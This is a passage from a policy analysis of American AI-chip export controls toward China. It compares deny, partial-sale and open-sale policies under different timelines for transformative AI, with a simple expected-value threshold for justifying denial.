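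A country's use of AI depends partly on its chips, because computing power limits how many copies of a model it can run as engineers, hackers or AI researchers.

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He argued that a lead of three to six months in models matters less than how quickly each country puts them to use. McGuire replied that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expects controls to lengthen the American lead, though the measured lead is still well under a year. Mallaby's objection is therefore strong for current models, but weaker if the number of copies of a model that a country can run becomes decisive.

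### Four policies and three arrival periods

Washington has at least four options for selling AI chips:

- **Deny China:** refuse China chips and limit sales to other countries strictly enough to prevent most leakage.
- **Sell China older chips:** allow limited sales of chips a generation or two behind, as the January 2026 rule did with the H200.
- **Deny China but sell widely elsewhere:** refuse China chips and sell to most other countries with few conditions beyond checks on diversion and renting.
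- **Sell widely to all:** let Chinese companies buy the same chips as everyone else.

The comparison below assumes that the controls on advanced chipmaking machines stay in place, since both strategies give reasons to keep them.

| Policy | Arrival before 2030 | Arrival in the 2030s | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny China | Largest American lead; lost sales matter little | Lead probably lasts, but strict limits drive some foreign buyers away | Poor if China makes its own chips and competes for those buyers |
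| Sell China older chips | Smaller lead, with the chips in use when they matter most | Chips sold in 2026 are wearing out; any benefit depends on Beijing | Some Chinese developers may still use American software |
| Deny China but sell widely elsewhere | Large lead if officials prevent most leakage | Lead probably lasts, and American companies keep most foreign customers | Chinese market mostly lost, other markets still open |
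| Sell widely to all | Smallest lead; a Chinese laboratory could match the best American ones | Could slow Huawei's growth if Beijing allows imports | Best result if Beijing allows imports; otherwise little better than selling elsewhere |

For arrival before 2030, the main question is how much computing power sales would add in China. Jensen Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market equals about 11% of Nvidia's current revenue. If China had received that share of Nvidia's output in 2026, the sales would have come to:

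23 million × 0.11 ≈ 2.5 million H100s

That is almost three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Counting only these two companies' chips, the rest of the world would have received about six times as much new computing power as China, instead of 26 times.

The United States would still have been ahead in total computing power, but the sales would have been enough for two clusters the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. A single Chinese laboratory could then have matched the best-equipped American one, which matters more than the national total if one laboratory can make the decisive advance. Huang benefits from a high estimate of the market, but the Chinese government could also pay for more chips than its companies would buy on their own.

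Selling older chips carries the same risk on a smaller scale. The sales BIS approved by May 2026 would have been a poor choice under early arrival, because they would have eased China's shortage of training chips without giving American companies much of the inference market.

CSIS projects that a leading model will need more chips by 2030 than China can gather, which supports denial even if arrival comes in the 2030s. The argument for selling in that case is that Chinese chipmaking will have improved by then. The projection could fail if developers learn to train models across many separate sites or with much less computing. CSIS also warns that China may get around the controls in a way American planners do not expect, much as it became the leading maker of electric cars without first mastering petrol engines.

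By the 2030s Huawei may also have spare chips to export. Restricting sales outside China would then lose American firms more market share, because buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia could turn to a real competitor. A government that had waited several years for American licences might be more willing to switch. This is the main reason to prefer selling widely outside China to stricter denial.

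Selling to everyone works best under late arrival, because the chips sold in 2026 would be scrap by the 2040s and American companies might have kept some Chinese customers. But if Beijing continued to restrict American chips, the United States would have taken the early risk for little in return.

Denying China chips while selling widely elsewhere holds up best of the four policies. It keeps most of the American lead if transformative AI comes early, and most foreign customers if it comes late. Its main weakness is leakage, since each sale to a third country creates another place where Chinese companies might rent or divert chips. The checks that prevent leakage must be light enough for honest buyers to accept, or the policy turns into the stricter form of denial.

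### How likely early arrival has to be

A simple calculation shows how likely early arrival must be to justify refusing a sale. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let:

- *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives while the chips still matter
- *B* be the gain from denial if it does
- *C* be the cost of denial if it does not

Denial has a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of costing *C*. It is better than selling if the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

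*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which gives:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the gain is 10 and the cost is 2, *p* must exceed 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. If leakage halves the gain to 5, *p* must exceed 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. Other assumptions move the threshold much further:

| Assumption | *B* | *C* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Leakage halves the gain | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Controls greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking | 10 | 5 | 33% |
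| A lead in computing power brings little advantage | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Beijing would admit only the chips it needs most | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

In the last row, the cost and the gain both fall because Beijing would keep out many chips anyway. The cost falls further because China would import the chips that help it most and reserve the rest of the market for its own suppliers. Chinese officials reportedly did something close to this with the H200.

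The chance *p* covers only the period when the chip would matter, which for a chip refused in December 2026 would start in mid-2027 at the earliest and might last until about 2031. If Metaculus' "general AI" counts as transformative, its median date of November 2030 implies a *p* somewhere near one half, enough to justify denial in most of these cases. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20% (an 80% chance that it comes this century, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it does). Their *p* for 2031 would be lower still, so they might approve the sale in the starting case.

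For chipmaking machines, *p* covers a much longer period. A machine delivered in 2027 could still be making chips in the late 2030s, so even the experts' 20% would exceed the threshold of 17%. The US probably also loses less by refusing to sell machines than by refusing to sell chips, because refusing machines hinders Huawei instead of giving it customers. Equipment controls therefore pass this test under a wider range of forecasts than chip controls.

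### Disagreements about the gain and the cost

The gain from denial depends on what a lead in AI is worth. Sullivan told CNN that in World One the winner would take "a heck of a lot", including military and economic advantages and faster progress in other sciences. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will get a lead large enough for global dominance, because that would require a breakthrough the other could not copy. Segal describes how this might happen if AI systems became good enough at AI research to improve themselves rapidly and the gap between leaders and followers widened.

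Denial might also make early arrival more dangerous. Sullivan and Feldman think that in World One the United States and China would need to cooperate to avoid losing control of superintelligence. Transformer argues that talk of a race has already damaged the trust such cooperation requires. If export controls add to the mistrust, the gain *B* is smaller than a comparison of computing power suggests. But Beijing might take an agreement on restraint more seriously if it were behind. The Biden administration also reached a limited agreement with China on AI and nuclear weapons while the chip controls were in force.

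American policy partly determines how much leakage reduces the gain. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an expert named Sanders, who says that with enough political will the United States could make chip smuggling negligible, for example by verifying chips' locations. He considers the controls effective even with present smuggling, because they make AI development more expensive for China.

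The largest disagreement is over the cost *C*. Paul Triolo, whose essay is the subject of Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, wants clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry. Another Asia Society essay, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, disputes the claim that controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. It reports that Triolo would remove the controls on memory chips and limit the others to the most advanced technology. Triolo's view of the cost is right only if China would be much further from self-sufficiency without the controls, which nobody can observe.

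Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes the other argument for selling, that supplying China keeps it dependent. It argues that Beijing wants to buy American chips while it builds its own industry. If so, the United States gives up little besides revenue when it refuses a sale, because selling would not bring much lasting influence.

Export controls can also cause harm outside the chip industry. China has retaliated with restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, and Perry World House thinks fear of these restrictions led Washington to relax its technology policy. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that if controls make China less dependent on Taiwanese chips while the United States still needs them, Chinese leaders may think a war over the island would hurt America more than China. Even a small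 increase in the chance of such a war could outweigh all the revenue from chip sales.

By contrast, any military benefit of denial lowers *C*. If chips help an army design weapons or break codes without transformative AI, denying them is useful even when AI develops slowly. McGuire's claim that the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what" implies that *C* is zero or less, in which case denial is right at any value of *p*. The Brookings commentary implies a low *p* and a high *C*. Both positions are consistent, and forecasts alone cannot settle the disagreement.

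### Which decisions Washington can reverse

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the future they consider most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones, and ask which policies they could reverse if they were wrong. Refusing to sell a chip has an advantage on reversibility, because Washington can lift a refusal the next day but cannot recall a chip that is already in China.

Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. McGuire notes that if Chinese companies did all their work on American cloud services, the United States could cut off their access, provided it knew which accounts were theirs. They would still keep any models they had already trained. Selling a chipmaking machine is the hardest to reverse, though the buyer may need foreign help to maintain it.

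Lifting a ban does not necessarily bring the customers back. Nvidia's H20 sales barely recovered after a ban of only three months. The ban had given Beijing more reason to keep companies away from a supplier that Washington could cut off. A longer ban would also give developers time to rewrite their software for Chinese chips, and they might then see little reason to return.

Repeatedly reversing policy is itself harmful. Chatham House calls the recent mixture of looser and tighter American rules "the worst of both worlds", because companies and governments in the supply chain cannot plan around it. A factory owner deciding where to invest, or a ministry choosing a supplier for ten years, may prefer a strict but lasting rule to a generous one that could disappear. The freedom to change policy is therefore most useful if officials seldom use it and explain in advance what would lead them to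 change course.

Sullivan and Feldman suggest that intelligence agencies watch how fast the best AI is improving, how quickly rivals copy it and how much China invests. For chip sales, officials could also watch whether Huawei has chips it cannot sell and whether Beijing lets companies use American chips for inference. Selling to China would be much easier to defend than it was in December 2026 if Huawei had a surplus, Beijing allowed American chips for inference and forecasters moved transformative AI back to the 2040s.
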